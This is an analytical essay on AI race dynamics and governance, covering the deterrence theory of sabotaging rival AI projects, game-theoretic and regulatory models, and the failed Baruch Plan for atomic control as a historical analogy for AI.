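States can also attack each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state bidding for superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it loses control of the system and endangers everyone or keeps control and can dominate them. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project, by means ranging from a covert cyberattack that degrades a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider such sabotage relatively easy, and conclude that no state will dare to make the bid and that the AI superpowers already deter each other in this way. To keep this deterrence stable, they want states to announce how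 they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

The argument has actors, choices and payoffs but no equations. A modeller might start with a rival that would lose L if the project succeeded, could stop it with probability q, and expects to lose K from retaliation if it attacks. The rival attacks if qL is greater than K, so L must be more than 1.25 times K if sabotage works 80 percent of the time, and more than five times K if it works 20 percent of the time. The conclusion depends on sabotage remaining likely to succeed, and labs have their own reasons to make it harder.

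Under the nuclear doctrine, states threaten to retaliate after an attack that nobody could overlook. Under MAIM, they threaten to act before the dangerous system exists, so they have to discover the project in time and judge that it has gone too far. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this requires red lines that rivals can monitor and have clearly communicated, as well as the ability and the will to carry out the threat. It also requires lab security strong enough to keep AI systems out of the hands of criminals and terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage the work. As for the will, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

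In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum count deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race but raise two objections. Threats of sabotage could escalate into war, and if labs became very hard to infiltrate or hack, missiles would be the only threat left. One reply is that the theory reserves physical attacks for the last resort. Another is that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up. The first reply doesn't help in the case that worries Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum most, because a state facing well-defended labs would have nothing else to try first.

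### How the number of firms changes the race

Governments also influence how many labs there are, for example by allowing mergers or funding a public lab. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe they call doom. The industry's total resources are fixed. When more firms share them, each spends a larger part of its share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

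A firm without rivals only delays its prize by slowing down to work on safety, but a firm with rivals may lose the prize altogether. Each additional rival also makes a firm less likely to win and its own precautions less likely to matter, as in the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though AGI has a negative expected value for whoever achieves it. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 10 to the winner, doom is worth −20 to every firm, and the risk of doom is 40 percent. The winner's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. A firm that drops out while the others continue at the same risk expects −8, so firms keep racing. With these payoffs, the winner's expected value turns negative when the risk of doom exceeds one third. Each additional firm raises the risk, so the critical number is the number of firms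 at which the risk passes one third.

In an account of the research published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they are in the market, so they may as well try to win. The economists think this helps to explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing billions and asking for regulation. That may be right, but a company could also want regulation because its smaller competitors would find it harder to comply.

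Limits on resources such as computing power don't always help in this model. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can go toward safety as well as speed, so a cap on computing power could make a concentrated industry more dangerous. UChicago Harris reports that a publicly funded lab that put safety first could make its private competitors more cautious. It also reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the follower may keep racing.

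The result about splitting resources depends on a fixed pool. A new lab that raises its own money from investors enlarges the pool, so the result does not cover that case.

### Regulators who are still learning

A regulator may have to act before anyone knows how harmful a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology in that situation. They study the use of AI across industries, not the race to develop it. In their model, the new technology grows faster than the old one but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster occurs, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Society becomes more confident that there will be no disaster as time passes without one.

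In one example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and a coming disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and about 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting in the sectors with the least potential for harm, and extend it to the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

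The tax that would make firms adopt a technology at the right time helps to explain why a better technology should spread more slowly. Firms adopt too early because they ignore part of the damage they might do to others. Suppose that after a disaster, the ignored damage in a sector would equal the sector's whole output every year. Suppose also that the probability of a disaster in the first year is 1 percent and that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to give it up, so a sector has a 0.5 percent chance of being stuck with the technology after one. The damage grows with the technology, because a more capable system does more harm when someone misuses it. With growth at 2.6 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, the damage has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 years of output. The tax is 0.5 percent of that, or 36 percent of the sector's output. With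 growth at 3.8 percent, the present value is 500 years of output, and the tax is 250 percent. Growth is then so close to the discount rate that little is lost by delaying adoption, while a permanent mistake does enormous damage.

Where a regulator can't set a separate tax for every sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and high-risk ones must wait until a set date. Their analysis assumes that society learns at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that they assumed this mostly for simplicity and that early adoption might speed up learning.

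Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, thinks that most learning about a technology's effect on society can come only from using it, so a regulator who delays its use would learn little. He cites work by Joshua Gans on when it is best to let the industry grow despite the risks, or even to speed up its growth so that the harms appear sooner. He also cites a model he built with another economist. In it, AI companies know more about the harms than the regulator does, and more competition makes it harder for the regulator to get that information.

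Callander also argues, informally, that as an industry grows it gains money, employees and public sympathy, which it can use to block regulation. By the time a regulator knows what the rules should be, the industry may be strong enough to resist them. His example is the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor in the American elections of 2024. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, the government's power to act never declines. Callander's remedies include giving an independent agency authority over AI in advance, and keeping the richest parts of the industry separate from those that employ the most people.

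Regulators also have to decide how hard to punish unsafe work. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the AI race with evolutionary game theory. Developers in such models copy others who are doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium, so a strategy spreads if it earns more than the alternatives. The paper derives separately the conditions under which safe behaviour is best for the group and those under which it spreads. A penalty can help when safety is best for the group but doesn't spread on its own.

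It can also do harm. Suppose that a safe developer earns 5 among safe developers and 2 among unsafe ones, and that an unsafe developer earns 7 and 4 respectively. Unsafe behaviour spreads until everyone earns 4. A fine of 5 reverses this, and everyone ends up earning 5. Now suppose that the technology is less dangerous than the regulator believes, so that unsafe developers earn 6 among themselves. The same fine still makes everyone behave safely, but each now earns 5 instead of 6. (These invented payoffs leave out harm to outsiders, which would strengthen the case for the fine.)

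A government also has to be willing to enforce the fine. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) treats enforcement as a strategy that can spread or die out like any other. In its simulations, high rewards and severe penalties lead to a state where governments regulate, AI companies produce accurate information and users rely on it. The model doesn't include a race, but it drops the usual assumption that the regulator will do its job.

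Elected governments also need votes. *When the Middle Class Undermines Progress* (Denisenko and Sonin, 2026) studies voters who may gain or lose from regulation that favours AI. Voters who don't know how they will fare may oppose such a reform for fear of losing, but telling them more can also reduce support. In another invented example, each of 100 voters has a 45 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 55 percent chance of losing 5. Each expects to gain 1.75 on average, so all vote for the reform. If a trial then reveals who the 55 losers are, the reform loses its majority.

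For this reason, Denisenko and Sonin expect regulatory sandboxes to meet resistance. This is awkward for Acemoglu and Lensman's approach, because their planner benefits from everything society learns, whereas a politician may prefer not to learn. Denisenko and Sonin also conclude that a larger middle class makes reform harder, and that compensating losers wins the most support when the welfare case for it is weakest. These results concern jobs and incomes. A model in which voters fear a catastrophe that would hit everyone might give different results, because it would have no separate group of losers to identify.

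### Decisions inside a lab, and between labs and states

Roussel and colleagues concede that nations aren't really single actors. An American governing party must also win an election every four years, which may lead it to act against the country's long-term interest. Labs are divided too, but none of the models here includes a board that can dismiss a chief executive, investors waiting for a product, employees who might resign in protest, or a safety policy the company can rewrite.

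These omissions could change the results. With the numbers in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.9 may pace, and one that puts it at 0.3 will race. If three of a company's five directors believe the first figure and two believe the second, replacing one director could change the company's strategy even if the technology and the rivals stay the same. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can gain by committing itself to caution. Whether a published safety policy amounts to such a commitment depends on who can change it and how quickly.

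*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) comes closest to modelling what happens inside a firm. Following the economist Masahiko Aoki, Harré treats a company as a set of linked games between its parts. He combines this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that divides a change in average performance into the effect of competition between groups and the effect of selection within them. In principle, this could describe a product team that gains influence by launching quickly while the company as a whole becomes less safe. But Harré studies how companies absorb AI systems that act on their own, which is a different problem from deciding to delay a training run.

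The relation between labs and states is only partly modelled. Acemoglu and Lensman's government taxes firms, and the government in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model can run its own lab, but neither faces a foreign competitor. The states in the models by Stafford and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues do face one, but they have no companies to persuade, so development stops if such a state decides to pause. None of these models can therefore show what happens when a government wants to restrain its own labs but fears another country's, or when a lab uses that fear to argue against restraint. Nor do they cover how states would check each other's compliance, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled for arms control.

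Sabotage raises the same difficulty. The project a rival state would attack may belong to a private company whose managers never meant to seek dominance and whose government may not know how far the project has advanced.

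## What one historical case can show: the early attempts to control atomic energy

In models that treat a country as a single actor, the country usually knows its own strength. But in 1946 the size of the American atomic stockpile was so secret that the country's own war planners didn't know it. That January they picked 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of the year the United States had about seven. President Harry Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this episode in a study of the years 1943 to 1951, when governments first tried to decide who should control atomic energy.

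Historians defend their method with details like these. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms see each other's capability at every moment. A modeller who relaxed that assumption would probably make each side unsure about the other. It's hard to imagine anyone adding a president who is wrong about his own arsenal, or an envoy who rewrites a plan because he refuses to present someone else's work, unless a real episode had suggested it. But archives hold far more details than anyone can use, and a historian with a favourite lesson can nearly always find some that support it. Researchers who work with cases have therefore developed rules for choosing and weighing them.

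### From an episode to an explanation

In *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005), the political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett ask researchers to begin by saying what their case is a case of. Zaidi and Dafoe wanted an early attempt to govern a powerful new technology. They chose nuclear technology over aviation, chemical weapons and the internet because people recognised its power at once, many thought it threatened human survival, rival states competed over it, and the science was complex and moving fast. The case is also interesting because a government seriously considered giving up its monopoly on a weapon, but this is rare, which is a reason to doubt that the case is typical.

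In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard to use history, recommend that decision-makers first separate what is known from what is unclear and what is presumed. One of their examples is the American campaign of 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. Officials knew that the virus had infected soldiers at one army base and killed one of them. They presumed that it would spread and kill as influenza had in 1918, but it didn't. Neustadt and May would have had them list the similarities and differences between 1976 and 1918 before the comparison shaped their thinking.

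These lists help someone decide whether a past case resembles the present. Finding out what caused the past outcome requires what George and Bennett call process tracing. The researcher follows the chain of decisions from the suspected cause to the outcome and, at each link, asks what evidence to expect under each rival explanation. Evidence is useful to the extent that one explanation makes it likely and the others make it unlikely.

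The following example is invented. Suppose a government refused a treaty, and a historian considers two explanations equally likely: the government disliked the terms, or it would have refused any terms. The historian then finds an instruction, written before the terms were known, telling diplomats to drag out the talks. Say that such a document would exist with probability 0.8 if the government would have refused anything, and with probability 0.2 if it only disliked the terms. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the second explanation rises from 50 percent to

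(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 percent.

A second document with the same probabilities would raise it to about 94 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. A copy of the same instruction in another file would add nothing. A newspaper article attacking the treaty would also add nothing if both explanations made such an article equally likely. Nobody can measure these probabilities in a real archive, and two historians may estimate them quite differently, but writing the estimates down at least shows where the historians disagree.

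### From Bohr's appeal to the Soviet refusal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, he urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating international control before an arms race started. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

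A month later, the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, usually said twenty. He believed the United States and its allies could corner the world's high-grade uranium, but he kept that effort secret, so few people could question his estimate. Secrecy rules also kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from arguing their side properly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. In Neustadt and May's terms, much of American policy rested on a presumption that officials had mistaken for a known fact.

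The politicians had mixed motives. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, at first wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its government in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he was proposing a covenant under which the Soviets would not develop the bomb and the West would not use it. He was about to retire, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the proposal offered him a legacy at little personal risk. In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee on international control, partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic diplomacy.

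The committee's report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted, appeared in March under the names of its two leading members, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee thought that inspecting national programmes would never be enough. It wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's fissionable raw materials and run every activity that could lead to a weapon, while states kept their power stations. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperative security rather than on immediate punishment. It also relied on "denaturing", which meant adding another isotope to reactor fuel in the hope of making it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical.

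Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present an American plan. Baruch didn't want to be a mere "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal, and he rewrote their plan. His version would have abolished the Security Council veto on atomic matters, punished violators swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, left mining and refining largely to private industry, and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. Oppenheimer might have talked him out of some of these changes, but Truman had dismissed Oppenheimer as a "cry-baby scientist" after their first private meeting and kept him away from policy. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

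Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban instead. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, punish violators under their own laws and keep the veto. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood their abstentions as a veto. The commission lasted until 1952, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post that looks for lessons for AI in the episode.

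### Why the plan failed

One explanation for the failure is Baruch's terms. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources before the Americans gave up anything important, and the Americans could then have walked away. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, the state of their research and the extent of their ore, and that Baruch was asking them to show both. A second explanation is that Joseph Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused any plan. A third is that the situation itself stood in the way of agreement, because inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to attack.

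All of these explanations predict the refusal, so it is not evidence for any one of them over the others. *Pravda*'s complaint that the plan let the Americans go on making bombs doesn't distinguish between them either, since a government would have printed that whether it had an honest objection or wanted a pretext.

The dates are better evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's changes can't have caused the commitment. A cautious leader, though, might have built a bomb as insurance and still been open to a deal. Gromyko's opening terms also count against the first explanation, since a government hoping for agreement would hardly have begun by demanding that the United States disarm within three months. By the same test, the Americans weren't looking for agreement either. Zaidi and Dafoe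 conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda.

Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If that was Stalin's reason, he was in something like a stag hunt, and he might have behaved differently towards a rival he trusted. If it was only an additional remark, Stalin simply wanted the bomb, as the second explanation holds. We can't tell from his testimony which reading is right, and Gromyko was a diplomat who had little autonomy under Stalin and was recalling events from forty years earlier. The evidence is weakest on Stalin's motives, where the explanations differ most. Zaidi and Dafoe say they concentrated on the United States because historians have written comparatively little about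 the Soviet side.

They conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing any one of them would not have changed the result. Clearer and better-informed policymaking probably wouldn't have saved the plan. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one in which Stalin died in the autumn of 1945 and his successors proved more accommodating, or one in which the two powers were equal in both atomic and conventional arms. If they are right, it's risky to pick out a single mistake, such as Baruch's possible mishandling of the veto, and advise people to avoid it, because the plan would have failed anyway.

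### The lessons researchers have drawn for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's most secure lesson, which doesn't depend on the outcome, is that a proposal to hand the most dangerous part of a technology to an international body became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. One case is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often to expect it. Much of the support was weak or cynical. Some backers wanted to be seen doing something, or to be able to blame the Soviets when the talks broke down, and they dropped the idea as soon as relations soured.

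Their advice on secrecy rests on more than one decision. Groves could win arguments by pointing out that his opponents didn't have the facts, and he may have been the source of the news stories about Soviet spies that damaged support for international control in February 1946. But he also approved publishing an official account of the bomb project in August 1945, because he thought it would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. A modeller who assumed that Groves preferred secrecy would have wrongly predicted that he would oppose publication.

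Zaidi and Dafoe describe the differences between AI and early nuclear technology as carefully as the similarities. Private companies are developing AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology. A state that can reliably retaliate gains little from more warheads, but nobody has found a similar plateau in the strategic value of AI. They also listed secrecy as a difference, because AI research was international and largely public when they wrote. That has changed since 2021. In 2026, for example, Anthropic at first gave its model Mythos to only about fifty organisations because of what it could do to their security systems. Anyone using Zaidi and Dafoe's list now would have to check each difference again.

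Some of the differences usually drawn between AI and nuclear technology also depend on a simplified version of nuclear history. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, rejects the story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people who built the early nuclear order doubted that anyone could stop the spread. She also disputes the claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. States negotiated that line, and most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons began with a disagreement about where it lay.

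*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language papers and reports, then followed up their references. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses such as weapons. The 43 works fall into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

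According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) uses Soviet spying on the bomb project to argue against leaving safety work until just before a lab reaches powerful AI. In Ord's view, the key ideas would leak even under wartime security, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have very little time to spend on safety. Rosenthal and Stern (2019), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, give another reason why secrecy failed. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the greatest secret, which was that a bomb could be built at all.

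But even with excellent spies, the Soviet Union needed four years to catch up, because it still had to find uranium and build reactors. A lab with a four-year lead would have a good deal of time for safety work. Ord's conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that a rival in AI can put stolen knowledge to use quickly. There is some reason to accept this assumption. One of the works in Hatz's review points out that nuclear technology has no real equivalent of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. A thief who copies the weights needs only the computers to run the system.

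Hatz also describes a study that Boudreaux and colleagues published at the American research organisation RAND in 2025. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that no country should expect its rivals to regard such a plan for AI as fair. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Their advice is probably sound, but the case supports it less firmly than it seems to, because if Stalin would have refused any plan, a fair one would have failed too.

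Hatz's central finding is that many of these comparisons don't depend on the two technologies being closely alike. Some supply concepts, such as deterrence, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reworked into their theory of threatened sabotage. Some are warnings, which may rest on a difference. The many papers explaining why an atomic inspectorate would struggle with software, for example, are useful because software differs from uranium. Others make bold options respectable. Bohr's proposal of international control to Churchill and Roosevelt, for instance, makes it seem more reasonable to propose an international monopoly on AI chips.

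This answers critics who think that listing a few differences is enough to dismiss the comparison, but it doesn't show that the comparisons lead to good decisions. A borrowed concept may carry assumptions that no longer hold, and a respectable option can still be a bad one. Hatz's criteria also make a negative verdict harder to find, because a paper arguing that nuclear history is not useful for AI would probably make no recommendation and so would not be among the 43.

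### One case and the risk of a bad analogy

Zaidi and Dafoe call the single-case problem "n=1", meaning a sample of one. A single large shock could have changed the outcome, so they advise readers to learn less from the outcome than from the many moments along the way when officials received information, formed beliefs and changed their minds. These moments give a researcher more than one observation, but they aren't independent. Groves appears in a great many of them, and a different general might have changed several at once.

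The missing counterfactual is harder to overcome, because nobody can rerun 1946 with the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan to see how Stalin responds. As a result, readers draw whichever lesson they find most natural, and the following readings all fit the facts well enough. Boudreaux and colleagues see a plan that was unfair to the weaker side. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, sees states that wouldn't give up sovereignty even for humanity's sake. Signore Galilei takes the episode to suggest that a single global monopoly is less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, but is unsure which lessons matter most. Half a century earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* offered the reasons for the failure as guidance for the second round of Soviet-American talks on strategic arms.

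The lesson also depends on the dates a study covers. A study that stops in 1951 is about a failure followed by an arms race, but one that continues can also cover the limited spread of nuclear weapons. In 1960, John F. Kennedy saw indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' collection, nine states had nuclear weapons in 2023, and only three of them acquired theirs after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

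The best-known study of the effects of bad analogies is Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), about the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Officials compared Vietnam with Korea, the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Khong found that the comparison with Korea influenced them most. It led them to believe that they were facing aggression by one state against another, that the stakes were high, that intervention could succeed, and that China might enter the war if they escalated too far. The fear of Chinese entry helps explain why they chose gradual bombing over a heavier campaign.

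Khong argues that the analogies shaped the officials' decision, against the sceptic's view that they had already made up their minds and used the analogies to sell it. He notes that they used the analogies in private as well, and that the Korean comparison accounts for the particular option they picked, not just for the decision to fight. The case is troubling for Neustadt and May's method because George Ball, the under secretary of state, did list the differences and failed to persuade his colleagues. He pointed out that South Korea, unlike South Vietnam, had had a stable government and the United Nations behind it. Drawing on psychology, Khong explains that people tend to pick an analogy for its surface resemblance and then read new evidence so that it fits.

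This is one more case, and a study of a disastrous decision will tend to find analogies that misled, so it can't show how often officials reason well from history. But it does give reason to doubt that a list of differences offers much protection when decision-makers can ignore the person who wrote it.

### Testing a current argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson argued for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. The two countries would use their joint lead to stop models as dangerous as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with bombs. He compared the AI labs, which have no counterpart in the nuclear case, to the five mafia families of New York. In an "admittedly imperfect" analogy, he compared the situation to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He wrote that for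 at least six months, the United States would have Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and China would have nothing to match them.

Ferguson acknowledged that the Soviets wouldn't discuss limits until they had caught up, but he expected China to do so while it was still behind. In his view, China needs talks now because being behind exposes it to a pre-emptive American attack, and because today's American leaders show much less restraint than Truman did.

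China was behind in advanced chips and leading models, but it is an assumption that its leaders would respond to this weakness by negotiating. As evidence of Chinese insecurity, Ferguson cited an article by the head of state security, Chen Yixin, calling for research on the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic assets. An official who wanted talks might have written that, but so might one who wanted to catch up as fast as possible, so the article is weak evidence of either intention.

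The nuclear case doesn't obviously support Ferguson either. The Soviet Union in 1946 was also behind and exposed. Over the next few years, several American generals favoured using force before it had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. Stalin built the bomb anyway, and his weakness gave him a reason to keep foreign inspectors out. Ferguson therefore has to explain why China would act differently, and he points to Truman's restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe's account suggests that other things also held the United States back. The public was tired of war, the planners didn't know where to strike, and the country had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. If Stalin was safer than he looked because the Americans lacked the means to attack, then a China facing an America that has them may indeed be more anxious to talk.

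A frightened China may also be more anxious to act. Ferguson worried that China would take control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the factories that make the most advanced chips, before the United States could exploit its lead. His paper therefore contains two predictions about what a frightened China will do, and the analogy can't show which is right. The length of the lead also matters. The Soviets were four years behind, whereas Ferguson quotes Anthropic's own estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. A government that expects to catch up in a year has less reason to accept limits while it is behind. The bargain in Stafford and Trager's model also depends on the size of the gap.

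A Chinese proposal would be better evidence if China made it while still behind and if its terms required China to give something up before the United States did. A demand that the Americans shut down their best models first would show very little, because Gromyko made a similar demand in June 1946, when Stalin was already building his bomb.

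## Looking for patterns across many technologies

Someone who studies only the atomic bomb can't tell which of its features shaped how governments controlled it. The bomb was enormously destructive, very expensive, dependent on scarce materials and held by states, all at once. Comparing technologies that share some of these features but not others can help separate their effects. If governments kept control of an expensive dangerous technology and lost control of a cheap one, cost probably mattered.

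*We've Been Here Before*, by the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, gives another reason to compare several technologies. Commentators on AI tend to focus on a single episode, usually the Manhattan Project or the 1975 meeting on genetic engineering at Asilomar in California, but each additional precedent draws attention to different harms. In the paper's three cases, nuclear secrecy raised questions of national security, genetic engineering worried people who lived near the laboratories, and forensic technology affected the civil rights of individuals.

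### Four technologies side by side

Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (RAND, 2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and also because they differ from one another.

The American government paid for the internet's early development and was one of its first customers, then privatised the network's backbone in 1995. Engineers set the technical standards through open discussion, and their standards body once refused a government request to make lawful surveillance easier.

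The attempt to control encryption went worse. In the 1970s academics invented strong encryption that anyone could use, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop it spreading. After a public dispute, the agency met with universities in 1979 and agreed on a limited review of research. But the talks lapsed, and banks and online shops came to need encryption. Companies turned against the export controls, and the government largely dismantled them in the late 1990s. Determined users had obtained strong encryption despite the controls, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

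In 1974, scientists halted certain genetic engineering experiments until they understood the risks. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar the next year and agreed on safety rules. Scientists later called for a similar pause on editing human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

| | Barriers to entry | Controllable physical assets | Severity of risk | Agreement about the risk |
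|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | High | Yes: fissile material, tests, missiles | Very high | Broad |
| Internet | Falling over time | Yes: network hardware | Low at first | Few people saw a risk to safety |
| Encryption | Low | No | A real security risk, set against economic benefits | Reached in 1979, then lost |
| Genetic engineering | Low | Yes: cell cultures, clinical trials | High | Broad in 1975, weaker for embryo editing |

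Encryption is the only one of the four technologies without a physical asset that governments could control, and Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of rules that depend on controlling software or model weights. But agreement over encryption also collapsed, so the table can't show which of the two caused governance to fail. Between 1979 and the 1990s, encryption remained just as hard to control physically, while agreement collapsed and governance failed. Between 1975 and 2018, genetic engineering still relied on physical assets that governments could control, but agreement weakened and someone broke the rules. Both comparisons suggest that agreement matters more than physical assets. However, the commercial stakes also rose in both cases and may have undermined agreement, which would be a bad sign for AI.

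A table like this also depends on the accuracy of the histories behind it. Vermeer credits the success of Asilomar in 1975 largely to consensus among researchers. Aidinoff and Kaiser think the scientists' own rules were a small part of that success. In June 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing on the experiments at Harvard and MIT. A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn, while the experiments faced the threat of a complete ban. The city's ordinance of February 1977 went beyond the federal guidelines and added regular inspections of laboratories. Cambridge still became a centre of the biotechnology industry. On their account, Asilomar is a precedent for binding law as much as for voluntary restraint.

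Vermeer concludes that parts of nuclear governance may suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes great resources to build and depends on assets that inspectors can monitor. These parts include an international agency that shares the benefits so that other countries needn't build their own systems. If AI poses little risk, he thinks governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If almost anyone can build dangerous AI, he warns against repeating the encryption controls and suggests following genetic engineering, which relied on shared norms and trusted scientific bodies.

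In late 2026, frontier AI meets most of the conditions for the nuclear model. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and training takes large numbers of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the nuclear regime a "proof of concept" for global governance of a sought-after technology with civilian and military uses. Anthropic treated the risk as serious when it restricted access to Mythos. Agreement is missing, because the September accord does not cover the speed of development and no Chinese lab signed it.

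The conditions are also temporary. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that better algorithms and hardware gradually bring a given capability within reach of developers with fewer chips. Vermeer's scenarios may therefore describe successive stages of one capability better than they describe alternative futures, since nuclear-style controls could work only in the early stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and a similar delay would be far too long for a window of 18 months.

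### The argument that AI will spread slowly

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws a more general pattern from the past in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses across most of the economy and combine well with other inventions. Ding argues that a country gains far more power by spreading such a technology through its whole economy than by inventing it first. The gains take decades and go to countries that train many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

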